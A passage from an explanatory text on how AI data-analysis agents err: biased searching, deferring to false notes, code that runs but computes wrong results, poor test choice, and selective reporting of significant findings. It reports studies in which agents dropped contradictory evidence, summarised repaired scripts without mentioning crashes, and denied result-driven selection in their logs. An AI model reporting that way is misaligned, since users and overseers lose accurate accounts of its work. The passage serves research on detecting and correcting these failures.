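In a data analysis, nobody knows beforehand whether the truth is broader or narrower than the hypothesis, and a compatible test can expose the error only if the truth is narrower. If the clinic's agent believes that reminders work in every department but they work in only two, checking more departments is a compatible test that will expose the mistake. If any message from the clinic reduces missed appointments, more data on reminders will keep agreeing with the hypothesis. The agent would need data on a message that does not mention the appointment, for which the hypothesis predicts no effect.

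### Gathering evidence

An agent can go wrong before it interprets any evidence, by searching only for evidence that fits its hypothesis. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, planted hypotheses to see how this happens. They generated 200 small collections of fictional documents, each with a question such as who wrote a certain set of tables. In each collection, three first-hand records supported the correct name and three later records supported a wrong one. The agent had eight actions, and could use each to run a keyword search or open a document. In one condition, the user said they believed the wrong name was the answer but were unsure, and asked the agent to check.

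Of the nine models with usable results, six became less accurate, with losses ranging from 15.2 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable loss. A correct suggestion generally improved accuracy, by up to 30.5 points.

The models went wrong at different stages. When the user suggested a wrong name, Luna's searches mostly stopped finding the opposing evidence. At least one document for the correct name appeared in about 20% of runs, compared with 76% without a suggestion. The share of Luna's searches that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. Because the search tool matched keywords, repeating the user's words would have had this effect even if Luna had no preference for the suggested answer. Qwen3-Next still found the opposing documents in most runs, but opened one in only about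 a quarter of them, down from 58%. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the opposing evidence but still answered wrongly more often than they did without a suggestion.

Two of Xiao and Yu's results count against the simplest version of the self-deception explanation, in which a model commits to its own first idea and then searches for support. When they asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only the 9.5-point gain, by GLM-5, was large enough to detect. They also gave agents notes on ten steps of fruitless searching, described either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's. The agents were no less willing to change direction when told the work was their own.

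The comparison with the user's suggestion is imperfect. The names were fictional, so a model had no basis for a first hypothesis, and its guess might have been vague or even correct. A user's wrong suggestion may also influence a model through trust or sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the people they talk to. Still, a handoff to a separate agent may resemble the user's suggestion more than the model's own guess, because the earlier conclusion reaches the agent from outside, often as part of its instructions.

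Xiao and Yu tested two corrective prompts on six models that had received the wrong suggestion. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion (points) | Change when told to seek opposing evidence (points) | Change when told to read both sides (points) |
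| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling the models to seek opposing evidence recovered most of the loss for four of the five affected models, but both prompts made MiniMax worse. With that instruction, MiniMax opened opposing evidence 7 points more often but became less accurate, whereas GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening hardly any more of it. Getting an agent to read opposing evidence is therefore only part of the remedy, since it also has to draw the right conclusion from it. The researchers describe these trials as exploratory, and the documents were only about 18 words long, so longer and messier sources might give different results.

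### Interpreting results

A note from an earlier stage can lead an agent to abandon a conclusion it has already verified. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges that gathered their own evidence with tools. The researchers added one false note, which was attributed to an authority, presented as coming from an earlier screening, and had no bearing on the right verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The smaller judges also invented support for the false verdict or stopped at the first sign of agreement. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

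Agents also notice problems in their evidence without changing their answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a test on biological data in which researchers removed or reversed the evidence behind the official answer. When they removed it, Claude agents noticed the loss but still gave answers that earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. When they reversed it, some runs kept the official answer, which could be reasonable if the agent trusted established biology over one odd dataset, but most of those runs never mentioned a conflict. In a chemistry example from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measurement showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the molecule anyway.

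An agent can also mistake weak evidence for success. *Agon* (2026), which presents a research system, describes a run in which a model's training error fell from 0.37 to 0.09. The agent reported that the model was learning, although the model's success rate on the task had stayed at zero. The agent had relied on a summary that seemed to show progress and had not gone back to the raw logs.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 recorded runs of research agents. In one, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro generated synthetic data on slip, the sliding of one surface against another, and trained several models to recognise it. None exceeded 85% accuracy, and the agent's main conclusion was that the hypothesis had been refuted.

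When discussing alternative explanations, the agent raised the right objection: its synthetic data might be harder than real data, in which case the test would understate the achievable accuracy. It called this plausible, then dismissed it with three arguments that did not address it. The first relied on a pattern in the results that followed automatically from how the agent had generated the data. The second relied on a perfect score in a condition without any touch, which had no bearing on how hard the slips were to detect. In the third, the agent compared two different kinds of model as if they were equivalent.

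The agent already had much better evidence from an earlier version of its synthetic data. Slips in that version had amplitudes between 0.4 and 1.2, and accuracy reached 100%. In the final version the amplitude was only about 0.15, against a fairly noisy background. The low accuracy therefore probably reflected how faint the agent had made the slips, and was weak evidence of whether models can detect real ones. The conclusion also scored zero for agreement with the published study behind the task.

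The agent protected a negative conclusion. Confirmation bias can favour "hypothesis refuted" as well as a preferred theory, and a reader may trust a refutation more because it looks like self-criticism. The record does not show why the agent changed the amplitude, and there can be good reasons to make an easy test harder. The agent could then have measured accuracy at several amplitudes between the two versions and compared those amplitudes with real slips. Fei and colleagues chose this run to illustrate a type of failure, so it does not show how often agents behave this way.

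They also describe a run in which no result could have contradicted the conclusion. The agent had the published temperatures at which four related compounds decompose. It adjusted six parameters until its model reproduced them to within about 0.1 °C, then presented the match as evidence that it had discovered a mechanism. Because the agent had fitted the model to those temperatures, the match showed only that the fitting had worked. An automated grader nevertheless gave the conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the published study.

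## Analysis code that runs without error and gives a wrong result

The agent that fitted its model to the decomposition temperatures concluded too much from accurate numbers. An agent can also start from wrong numbers if its code runs without error but does not calculate what the question requires.

Agents write most of their analyses in Python or R, and a program called an interpreter runs the code. The interpreter stops with an error if the code breaks the grammar of the language or attempts an impossible operation, such as subtracting a word from a number or reading a missing column. It cannot check whether the code answers the question the analysis is meant to answer, because it has no information about that question.

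In the clinic's data, comparing "Missed" with "missed" raises no error, and the script treats them as different values. Suppose the department that types the capital letter accounts for a tenth of the missed appointments in each group. The script leaves those appointments out of its count and returns missed-appointment rates of 12.6% and 14.4% instead of 14% and 16%. Both figures are believable, and the rate is still lower with reminders.

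An agent usually fixes the errors that stop its script, so the mistakes left in a finished script are mostly ones that raise no error. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested 450 scripts that language models wrote to calculate safety limits for construction sites under US workplace rules, and 384 of them ran. One model got the numbers wrong in 56.3% of its scripts that ran.

### An agent repeats a published eye study

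In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Keane and four co-authors compared an agent's work with an analysis that specialists had already published. The data covered 7,802 eyes with wet age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Doctors at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated these eyes with injections between 2008 and 2020. The original team had released its data and R script, so Keane's team had reference results for every step.

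The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used in three modes. In Chat mode it works through conversation and does not run scripts on its own. In Code mode it writes and runs R or Python on the user's computer. Cowork mode gives it the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. The researchers also varied how much guidance it got:

- **Prompt A** supplied only the data and asked for research questions.
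- **Prompt B** named three outcomes to study. The agent wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out.
- **Prompt C** supplied a detailed plan, based on the published methods, for the agent to carry out.

They ran each combination of mode and prompt three times, which makes 27 runs. The agent never received the original paper or script.

The AI model did well on the early stages. Its 18 research questions averaged 4.2 out of 5 for clinical importance, though only 3.0 for novelty, and all nine of its plans named suitable statistical methods. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 finished. Those 17 agreed closely on the simplest results, with a median time for an eye to reach good vision (defined as 70 letters on a standard eye chart) of 2.03 or 2.04 years in every run. Someone who checked only that the code had run and that the medians agreed would have found no fault with any of them.

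The faults showed up in other numbers, chiefly the hazard ratio and the concordance. A hazard ratio compares how fast an event happens in two groups, and is estimated with a standard method called a Cox model. In the published analysis, the hazard ratio for reaching 70 letters was 1.434 for every five letters of starting vision. This means that at any given time, among eyes that had not yet reached 70 letters, those that had started five letters better were reaching it at a 43% higher rate. For another of the three outcomes, how long an eye kept good vision, the event is losing that vision, so a ratio above 1 means that good vision is lost sooner.

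Concordance measures how well a model ranks patients. Therneau and Atkinson (2024) define it in *Concordance* as the share of pairs in which the prediction and the outcome go in the same direction. For example, if the model predicts that one eye will reach 70 letters sooner than another, and it does, the pair counts as correct. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The published model scored 0.749, so it ordered about three pairs in four correctly.

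### From extra rows to a clinical explanation

Run C_Cowork_2 shows how one fault in the code can lead to a medical claim. The agent, working in Cowork mode, had the researchers' detailed plan. It chose to write the analysis in Python, although the original team had used R.

Some information about an eye, such as how many injections it has had, changes during follow-up, so analysts give each eye several rows, one for each stretch of time. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026) explain in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* that whenever an event happens, the Cox model compares the current values of the patient who had the event with those of the other patients. The reference analysis had 35,949 rows. The agent's script divided the follow-up into more pieces and produced 83,088 rows.

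| | Published analysis | C_Cowork_2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming language | R | Python |
| Rows of data | 35,949 | 83,088 |
| Eyes analysed for the first outcome | 5,978 | 5,809 |
| Hazard ratio for reaching 70 letters | 1.434 | 1.261 |
| Concordance | 0.749 | 0.867 |
| Eyes that start with better vision keep it for | longer | less long |

Extra rows should do no harm by themselves, since two short rows with the same values hold the same information as one long row. They probably meant that the script had built or counted the intervals wrongly. For instance, if a concordance calculation treats rows as separate patients, it counts an eye with many rows many times. Keane attributes the inflated concordance to the over-splitting and notes that nobody could have detected it from the model's output alone.

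The error made the analysis look better. With a concordance of 0.867, the model appeared to order about 87% of pairs correctly, and few people look for a bug after a result that good.

The script also reversed an effect. In the published analysis, eyes that start with better vision keep good vision for longer, as one would expect. The agent's hazard ratio showed the opposite. The agent reported that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated" with a shorter spell of good vision and confidently offered a clinical explanation. The interpretation stage copied the number correctly, so comparing the text with the log would have revealed no discrepancy.

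The reversal gave the agent a good chance to find the fault, because a result that contradicts common sense about the disease is much more likely if the code is wrong. The agent used the word "paradoxically" in its own summary, but it had no instruction to recheck the code when an effect went in a surprising direction. The row count would have been an easier clue, but only for someone who knew roughly how many rows to expect.

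### Good plans, repeated errors and missing diagnostics

The quality of the agent's plans did not predict the quality of its code. In one of its two best plans, the agent specified that vision should enter the model in steps of five letters. The script entered vision as categories instead, and crashed. The agent repaired the script and described the repaired version in its summary without mentioning the crash. In the other, the agent ruled out adjusting for the number of injections, but the script adjusted for it and returned a hazard ratio of 1.329 instead of 1.434. The run with the vaguest plan analysed the right number of eyes and returned 1.427. Nine plans are too few to show that detail is useless, but a statistician who approved the two best plans would have had no warning that the code would depart from them.

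The researchers wrote a plan that stated exactly which eyes to include, and seven of the eight completed runs then matched the reference count of 5,978. (According to the study's text, all eight matched, but its table lists 5,809 for C_Cowork_2.) The plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model's formula, and explained why. The agent included it anyway. In four of the eight runs the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, while in the other four it stayed within 0.01 of the reference. Keane suggests that language models are more reliable at following the structure a plan describes than at leaving out what it forbids.

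All six Chat and Code runs under prompt B, which gave the agent only the outcomes, analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The script used a strict inequality, which dropped the 184 eyes exactly on the boundary, much as selecting patients "over 18" would leave out the 18-year-olds in a study of those "18 or over". One of the three Cowork runs also analysed 5,794 eyes. Someone who repeated the analysis six times as a check would have got the same wrong count each time, and would probably have trusted it more.

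The missing eyes made little difference here. Most of these runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is about 1.44 per five letters, close to the published figure. The same mistake could have changed the result if the boundary had been different or the patients at it had been unusual. Repeating the analysis was more useful for detecting the injection error, because a reader who saw hazard ratios of 1.22 and 1.43 from the same plan would know that something was wrong.

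The model could have caught the wrong count by checking it against the published one. When the researchers asked it about the original paper in separate sessions, without any files, it gave the published figure of 5,978 eyes, possibly with the help of a web search. But its analyses reported 5,794, and its summaries repeated the count from its own logs.

The agent also rarely checked whether its methods suited the data. A Cox model assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant throughout follow-up. If starting vision matters a lot in the first year and little in the fifth, a single ratio describes neither year accurately. Analysts usually test this assumption and check whether two explanatory variables overlap so much that the model cannot separate their effects. In the 27 original runs, the agent mentioned the hazard ratio assumption in one plan and never wrote code to test it. When the researchers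 later told it to run diagnostics and deal with any problems, it carried out the checks in 17 of 18 runs, so it was evidently able to do them.

These diagnostics would have been useful, because several of the main variables in the published analysis violate the constant-ratio assumption that one of them tests. The original script also treated two eyes from the same patient as independent, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. A perfect match with the reference numbers would therefore mean that the agent had reproduced the specialists' analysis, including its weaknesses.

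The study tested one model, which several newer models have since surpassed, on one dataset that people had already cleaned. It ran each combination three times, so its counts indicate what can go wrong but not how often. The modes differ in both tools and freedom, so the results do not show that freedom itself caused the errors.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found a similar need for prompting in much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. They asked 11 models for code that predicts risk from past records where earlier decisions had affected the outcomes. A child-welfare hotline, for example, needs to know how likely a child is to be referred again if nobody investigates. Its records include children whose families were helped after an investigation, some of whom did well because of that help. Code that learns from all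 the records will tend to rate similar children as safer than they would be without help. One remedy is to learn only from cases that nobody investigated, provided that the recorded details account for how the hotline chose which cases to investigate.

Without a hint, the five newest models used an acceptable method in 23% of their child-welfare responses, 2% of their healthcare responses and 78% of their employment responses. The employment data are famous among researchers who study cause and effect, which may explain the 78%. For the six older models, the figures were 0%, 0% and 20%. When the models were given a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes and when people would use the predictions, the newest ones gave 448 correct responses out of 450, and the older ones were right about half the time.

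In 57% of unprompted child-welfare responses from the newest models, the text stated that past decisions had shaped the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of those responses included a warning that the predictions did not apply to children left without help. A person who reads the whole response can act on that warning, but the next stage of a pipeline may receive only the predictions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and one of the researchers scored a sample by hand to check those scores. Nobody ran the code, so the study did not measure how wrong the predictions would have been.

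### Checks that run alongside the code

Data-analysis agents may fail most often by giving a wrong answer that looks normal. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called DS-STAR, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR already reviews its plans repeatedly, using the results of its code, but it scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking result with no sign of failure, and in another 84 it delivered nothing.

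Silent errors made up 69.8% of DS-STAR's failures and 41.8% of everything it delivered. The 41.8% may be too low, because the researchers examined only the runs that scored zero, and some tasks give credit for partly correct answers.

In one example, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying how their rows matched, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In another, the agent joined two tables by year, and the join dropped a year without warning.

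Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch such errors while the analysis is running. It first records what each data file contains and how much of the file it has inspected. The agent then uses eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing the values in a column or running a database query, and has to name the inputs to each operation. RADAR can therefore compare each proposed operation with what it has already observed about those inputs, and it can reject the operation or send back a warning.

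Suppose the agent queries for rows where the country is "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the values in that column, and it contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the list. If RADAR has only a preview of the column, it accepts the query, because "United States" might appear further down. RADAR also rejects columns that exist in none of the inputs, and prompts the agent for a pairing rule when it joins two tables without one. A query that runs but returns no rows triggers a warning rather than a rejection, since an empty result can be correct.

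The clinic's stray capital letter would probably get past these checks. The script looks for "missed", which appears in the column, so the rule about absent values would not reject the script. A list of the column's values would show both spellings, but the agent would have to request the list and notice the duplicate. RADAR can reject only what conflicts with its records, and it leaves the model to interpret the data.

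RADAR reduced silent errors by 28.6%, from 405 to 289, and tasks without any result from 84 to 24. Among delivered results, mistakes in transforming data, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but mistakes in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and remained the most common type. This is roughly what one would expect, because a bad join leaves evidence in the row counts, while nothing on record contradicts a well-formed query on the wrong set of patients.

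The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to see which were responsible. Switching off the checks, warnings and repairs raised the number of silent errors from 289 to 377. Keeping these features but starting the agent with only basic information about each file raised the number to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. The checks seem to depend heavily on a thorough inspection of the data beforehand.

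RADAR cost less and ran faster than DS-STAR on KramaBench's 104 tasks, at $1.16 in total and 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds. It scored 0.723, against 0.484 for DS-STAR and 0.768 for human experts. On another benchmark, it did slightly worse than DS-STAR on the easy tasks, at 80.6% against 86.1%, but about twice as well on the hard ones.

Reading the code afterwards is a weaker check than testing it against the data. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map. The code ran and saved the image, but the zone was not on it. A model trained to judge individual steps still marked the step correct. The researchers also had a checking model choose the best of 16 attempts at each task. Its choices were correct on 38.9% of tasks when it could only reason about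 the text. Letting it also run code on the data raised this to just 39.8%, so access to the data helps only if the checker runs a test that could reveal the mistake.

### Choosing and reading a statistical test

Even with clean data and code that does what the agent intended, the statistical test may not suit the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench to measure this problem. Its 425 tasks come from published economics and biology papers and from teaching materials in medical statistics. Each task gives the agent a hypothesis, a dataset and a description of the variables. The agent has to choose a test, run it in R, and report a p-value and a conclusion at the 5% threshold. The researchers took the correct answers from logged runs of the reference analyses, and experts reviewed every task.

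One task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity, the share of the sample that consists of cancer cells. A few extreme values dominated the data. Such values strongly influence linear regression, which fits a straight line and here gave a highly significant result. A Spearman test found no significant relationship. It uses only the order of the values, so how extreme they are has no effect. GPT-5.4 noticed the extreme values but still used linear regression. Its code was correct and its report read well, but the better test did not support the relationship it reported.

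Miao and colleagues gave each answer a lenient score and a strict score. Under the lenient score, an answer was correct if it reached the right conclusion about whether the result was significant. Under the strict score, its p-value also had to be near the reference. They compared p-values by converting each to a z-score, which expresses a result as a multiple of what chance would typically produce, and allowed a difference of less than 0.5. The clinic's result has a z-score of 2.74 and a p-value of 0.006, so any p-value between about 0.001 and 0.025 would count as correct.

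| Model | Easy tasks, right conclusion | Easy tasks, p-value also close | Hard tasks, right conclusion | Hard tasks, p-value also close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| The same model after training (Fisher-R1-7B) | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |

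The hard tasks need more specialised methods or contain deliberately damaged data. GPT-5.4 reached the correct conclusion on 58.3% of them, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Nearly half of those correct conclusions came with a p-value far from the reference. A benchmark that checked only the conclusion would have counted them as successes, and in a pipeline the wrong p-value would go on to the interpretation stage.

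With Fisher-R1, the researchers tried to fix the problem through training. They generated 8,642 tasks by simulation, so each had a known answer, and trained two small open models in two stages. The models first learned from 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had explored the data and checked the assumptions of a test before using it. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for a p-value close to the known answer and 10% for the right conclusion. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, reached 33.0% on the strict score for hard tasks, slightly above GPT-5.4.

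Miao and colleagues also examined one run of the smaller model on each of the 425 tasks, before and after training. Strict successes rose from 124 to 212. Most of the change came from a fall in operational failures, from 185 to 36, while errors in choosing the method fell from 50 to 29. If an operational failure means that the run produced no usable answer, the number of runs that finished without meeting the strict standard rose from 116 to 177, though their share of finished runs fell slightly, from 48% to 46%. The newly finished tasks may have been harder, which would hide some improvement in judgement. Still, a user of the trained model would see far fewer crashes but could trust a finished p-value only a little more.

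Of the 213 remaining failures, 78 came from the choice or set-up of the statistical model and 65 from the handling of damaged data. The researchers found no case where the p-value was miscalculated once the right records, statistical model and way of measuring uncertainty were in place. The trained model met the strict standard 23.1% of the time on tasks with damaged data, compared with 57.2% on tasks with clean data.

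P-Bench and the training tasks each treat one analysis as correct, which is sometimes too simple. One training example compares the response times of two groups of servers. A rank-based test gives a p-value of 0.018, while a common alternative that compares averages gives 0.071. The answer key accepts only the rank-based test. Response times often include a few very long ones, which is a good reason to prefer ranks. But an analyst who cared about the average delay could defend the other test, and would reach the opposite conclusion.

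## Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

An agent could defend either test of the servers' response times if it chose that test in advance. If it runs both and reports the smaller p-value, it can still defend each step, but that p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

Suppose reminders make no difference at the clinic. The agent compares the two groups and finds almost no gap. It then breaks the results down by department, since reminders might help some patients and not others. In one of the six departments, physiotherapy, patients who got a message missed clearly fewer appointments (p = 0.03). Physiotherapy patients book weeks ahead and could easily forget, so the result seems plausible, and the agent reports it. The code is correct and each step is reasonable.

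If the agent had planned to test only physiotherapy, it would get a p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck 3% of the time. But it would have reported whichever of the six departments had the smallest p-value, and the chance that at least one reaches 0.03 by luck is 1 − 0.97^6, or about 17%. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance is 26%.

The same problem can arise when the agent runs one test instead of six. If it glances at a table of percentages and tests only the department with the largest gap, the p-value is still misleading, because different data would have led it to test a different department. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths, and it can occur without any intent to deceive.

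### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often agents report a significant result when there is no effect. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, after 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of them, so a test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time.

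The request to the agents was fairly ordinary. It included the sentence "The team needs one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and invited them to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants. It also asked them to explain their choice, discuss the alternatives and acknowledge that the finding was exploratory.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Median number of tests the agent said it ran | Openings that gave no concrete reason for doubt | Openings that said the finding fails |
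| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% | 54% |

The last three columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result. Both Claude models ran more tests than Luna but led with a significant result less often. When they did lead with one, the start of the report usually included a warning that the finding was consistent with chance or was no longer significant after a correction.

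Nine outcomes at two follow-up points make 18 basic comparisons. An agent that always picked the smallest of those 18 p-values would find one below 0.05 in at most about 60% of the datasets. Luna's 98% therefore implies that it also searched through subgroups or different sets of control variables.

The false findings came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it, not from errors in the agents' scripts. The researchers took scripts that Luna had written for similar simulations and ran them on thousands of new datasets that contained no real effect. The scripts gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, as valid tests should.

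Simulated data might cause unusual behaviour, so the researchers also used data from three published studies. They shuffled the treatment in two of them and invented one for the third, so there was no real effect to find. Luna reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

In other settings, some agents did not choose their analysis based on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents took on pro- or anti-immigration views and then tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Twenty-two of the 37 agents using the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a significant result that suited their assigned view, while none using Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did.

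Sonnet 5.5 also resisted a much more direct request to lead with the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. The researchers gave it data on 410 fast-food restaurants, which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger had used to study New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage rise. Across repeated runs on parts of the data, Sonnet declined the request 97% of the time, and it chose the same analysis in about 90% of runs whether or not the result looked favourable. It sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data made little difference. However, the same model led with a false finding in 74% of the employment simulations, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

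### Replaying the agent to correct the p-value

Because an agent's behaviour varies so much, Gunsilius and colleagues measure it separately for each analysis. They estimate how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when that analysis gives a favourable result. Their method relies on the agent's ability to start again with no memory of its first attempt, which a human analyst can't do.

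Let u be the p-value the agent reported. The corrected p-value is the probability of a value of u or less when there is no effect and the agent has chosen this analysis. By Bayes' rule:

corrected p = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen if p ≤ u) ÷ Pr(chosen)

If the test is valid and there is no effect, Pr(p ≤ u) is u. The ratio of the other two terms is called the selection multiplier, λ, so the corrected p-value is u × λ.

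Suppose reminders have no effect in any of 10,000 clinics, and the physiotherapy test gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in 300 of them. If the agent reports that test in 10% of all the clinics but in 20% of those 300, λ is 2. It then reports the test for 1,000 clinics, 60 of which have a p-value of 0.03 or less. That is 6% of the reported physiotherapy results, so a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 after accounting for selective reporting.

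With a λ of 1, the agent's choice does not depend on the result and the p-value needs no correction. An agent that always reports the best result from six departments has a λ of about 5.6 at this p-value, which gives the 17% calculated earlier.

Only one dataset is available, so the method draws random subsamples from it. For the minimum-wage data, each subsample contained 150 of the 410 restaurants. The researchers first ran the agent's original script on every subsample and sorted the subsamples by whether the p-value was at least as small as the original one. They then started a fresh agent on each subsample with the original prompt. Each agent ran its analysis and then described its statistical model and the hypothesis it had tested. A reviewing model judged whether these matched the original analysis.

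If the agent chooses the analysis again in a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a share a₀ of the others, then:

corrected p = u·a₁ ÷ [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose that analysis again in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. That gives a λ of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043, which is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. However, the number of replays was limited, and the resulting margin of error extends to 0.052.

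Replays can also detect selection that an agent denies. In another test, Luna had to write a brief on immigration for a think tank. It ran the same regression on six survey questions about welfare and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, Luna described the comparison as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But λ was 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

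Selection was far stronger in the employment simulations. Luna chose its original analysis again in about 10% of favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others. The median λ was 19, so a typical p-value of 0.01 would become 0.19. The correction reduced the share of datasets with a false finding from 98% to 5.1%, and from 97% to 5.9% in the three real studies.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

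- **A fixed prompt.** The person using the agent must not revise the request after seeing some results, because the replays cannot reproduce that person's choices.
- **Independent units.** Patients or restaurants can be drawn at random, but the method does not cover time series or data in which neighbouring places affect each other.
- **Stable selection.** The agent's tendency to favour good results must be about the same on a subsample as on the full data, or at least no weaker. More replays cannot fix a mismatch.
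- **Repeated choices.** The agent must choose the same analysis reasonably often. A request to "find me something interesting" may produce a different analysis each time, and in 19 of the 99 employment datasets no replay matched the original.
- **Correct code and honest descriptions.** The p-value must have been valid for an analysis fixed in advance, and the agent must describe accurately what it did.

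The last assumption rules out the silent errors of the previous section. If the clinic's script skips entries of "Missed" written with a capital M, it will also skip them each time it is rerun on a subsample.

The replays take most of the time the correction needs. The simulations used 240 or 640 per analysis, and the minimum-wage study used 3,000. Running a finished script is much faster, since in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. The corrected test also misses more real effects than a test fixed in advance. When the researchers added a true employment gain of 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time and the test fixed in advance 79%. For a gain of 9.6 points, the figures were 88% and 99%.

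### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often try to adjust for having run many tests. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. If the clinic's agent had committed in advance to testing six departments and nothing else, this would work well and raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.18.

But the list of tests has to be fixed before anyone sees the data and include every analysis the agent might have reported. Agents count only the tests they ran. The clinic's agent might have tried age groups or days of the week if no department had stood out, but its count omits those tests because it never ran them.

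The counts also vary widely. On the full minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and used a variant of Bonferroni to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its counts ranged from 6 to 194. The replays led to 129 distinct analyses, so the list of 26 was too short to be valid, yet correcting for only those tests still erased the finding. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

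Agents also apply their corrections inconsistently. In the employment simulations, Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. No agent returned the corrected value as the p-value of its main finding, and only 7% to 25% of reports with a significant finding gave it in their opening lines.

Even when an effect is real, the verdict can depend on whether the agent happened to correct for multiple tests. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 datasets with a true effect on which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. Its verdicts kept the effect in 30 of the 49 datasets. The researchers also applied their own correction, ranking each p-value among those Sol had reported for the same analysis on data with no effect. This kept the effect in 39 datasets.

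### Sound analyses that disagree

Even a tightly defined question can produce a range of results to select from. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left every other decision to the agents. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The others were about how AI assistance affects programmers' speed and how television news is linked to political views. The agents ran on four models, all since superseded.

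The researchers also gave five groups of agents different instructions. One group got neutral instructions, one was told that the hypothesis was probably false, and one that it was probably true. A fourth was told to search exhaustively for the analysis that most supported the hypothesis, within technically defensible practice. The fifth got a more forceful version of the fourth group's instructions, which also told it not to mention the search in the report.

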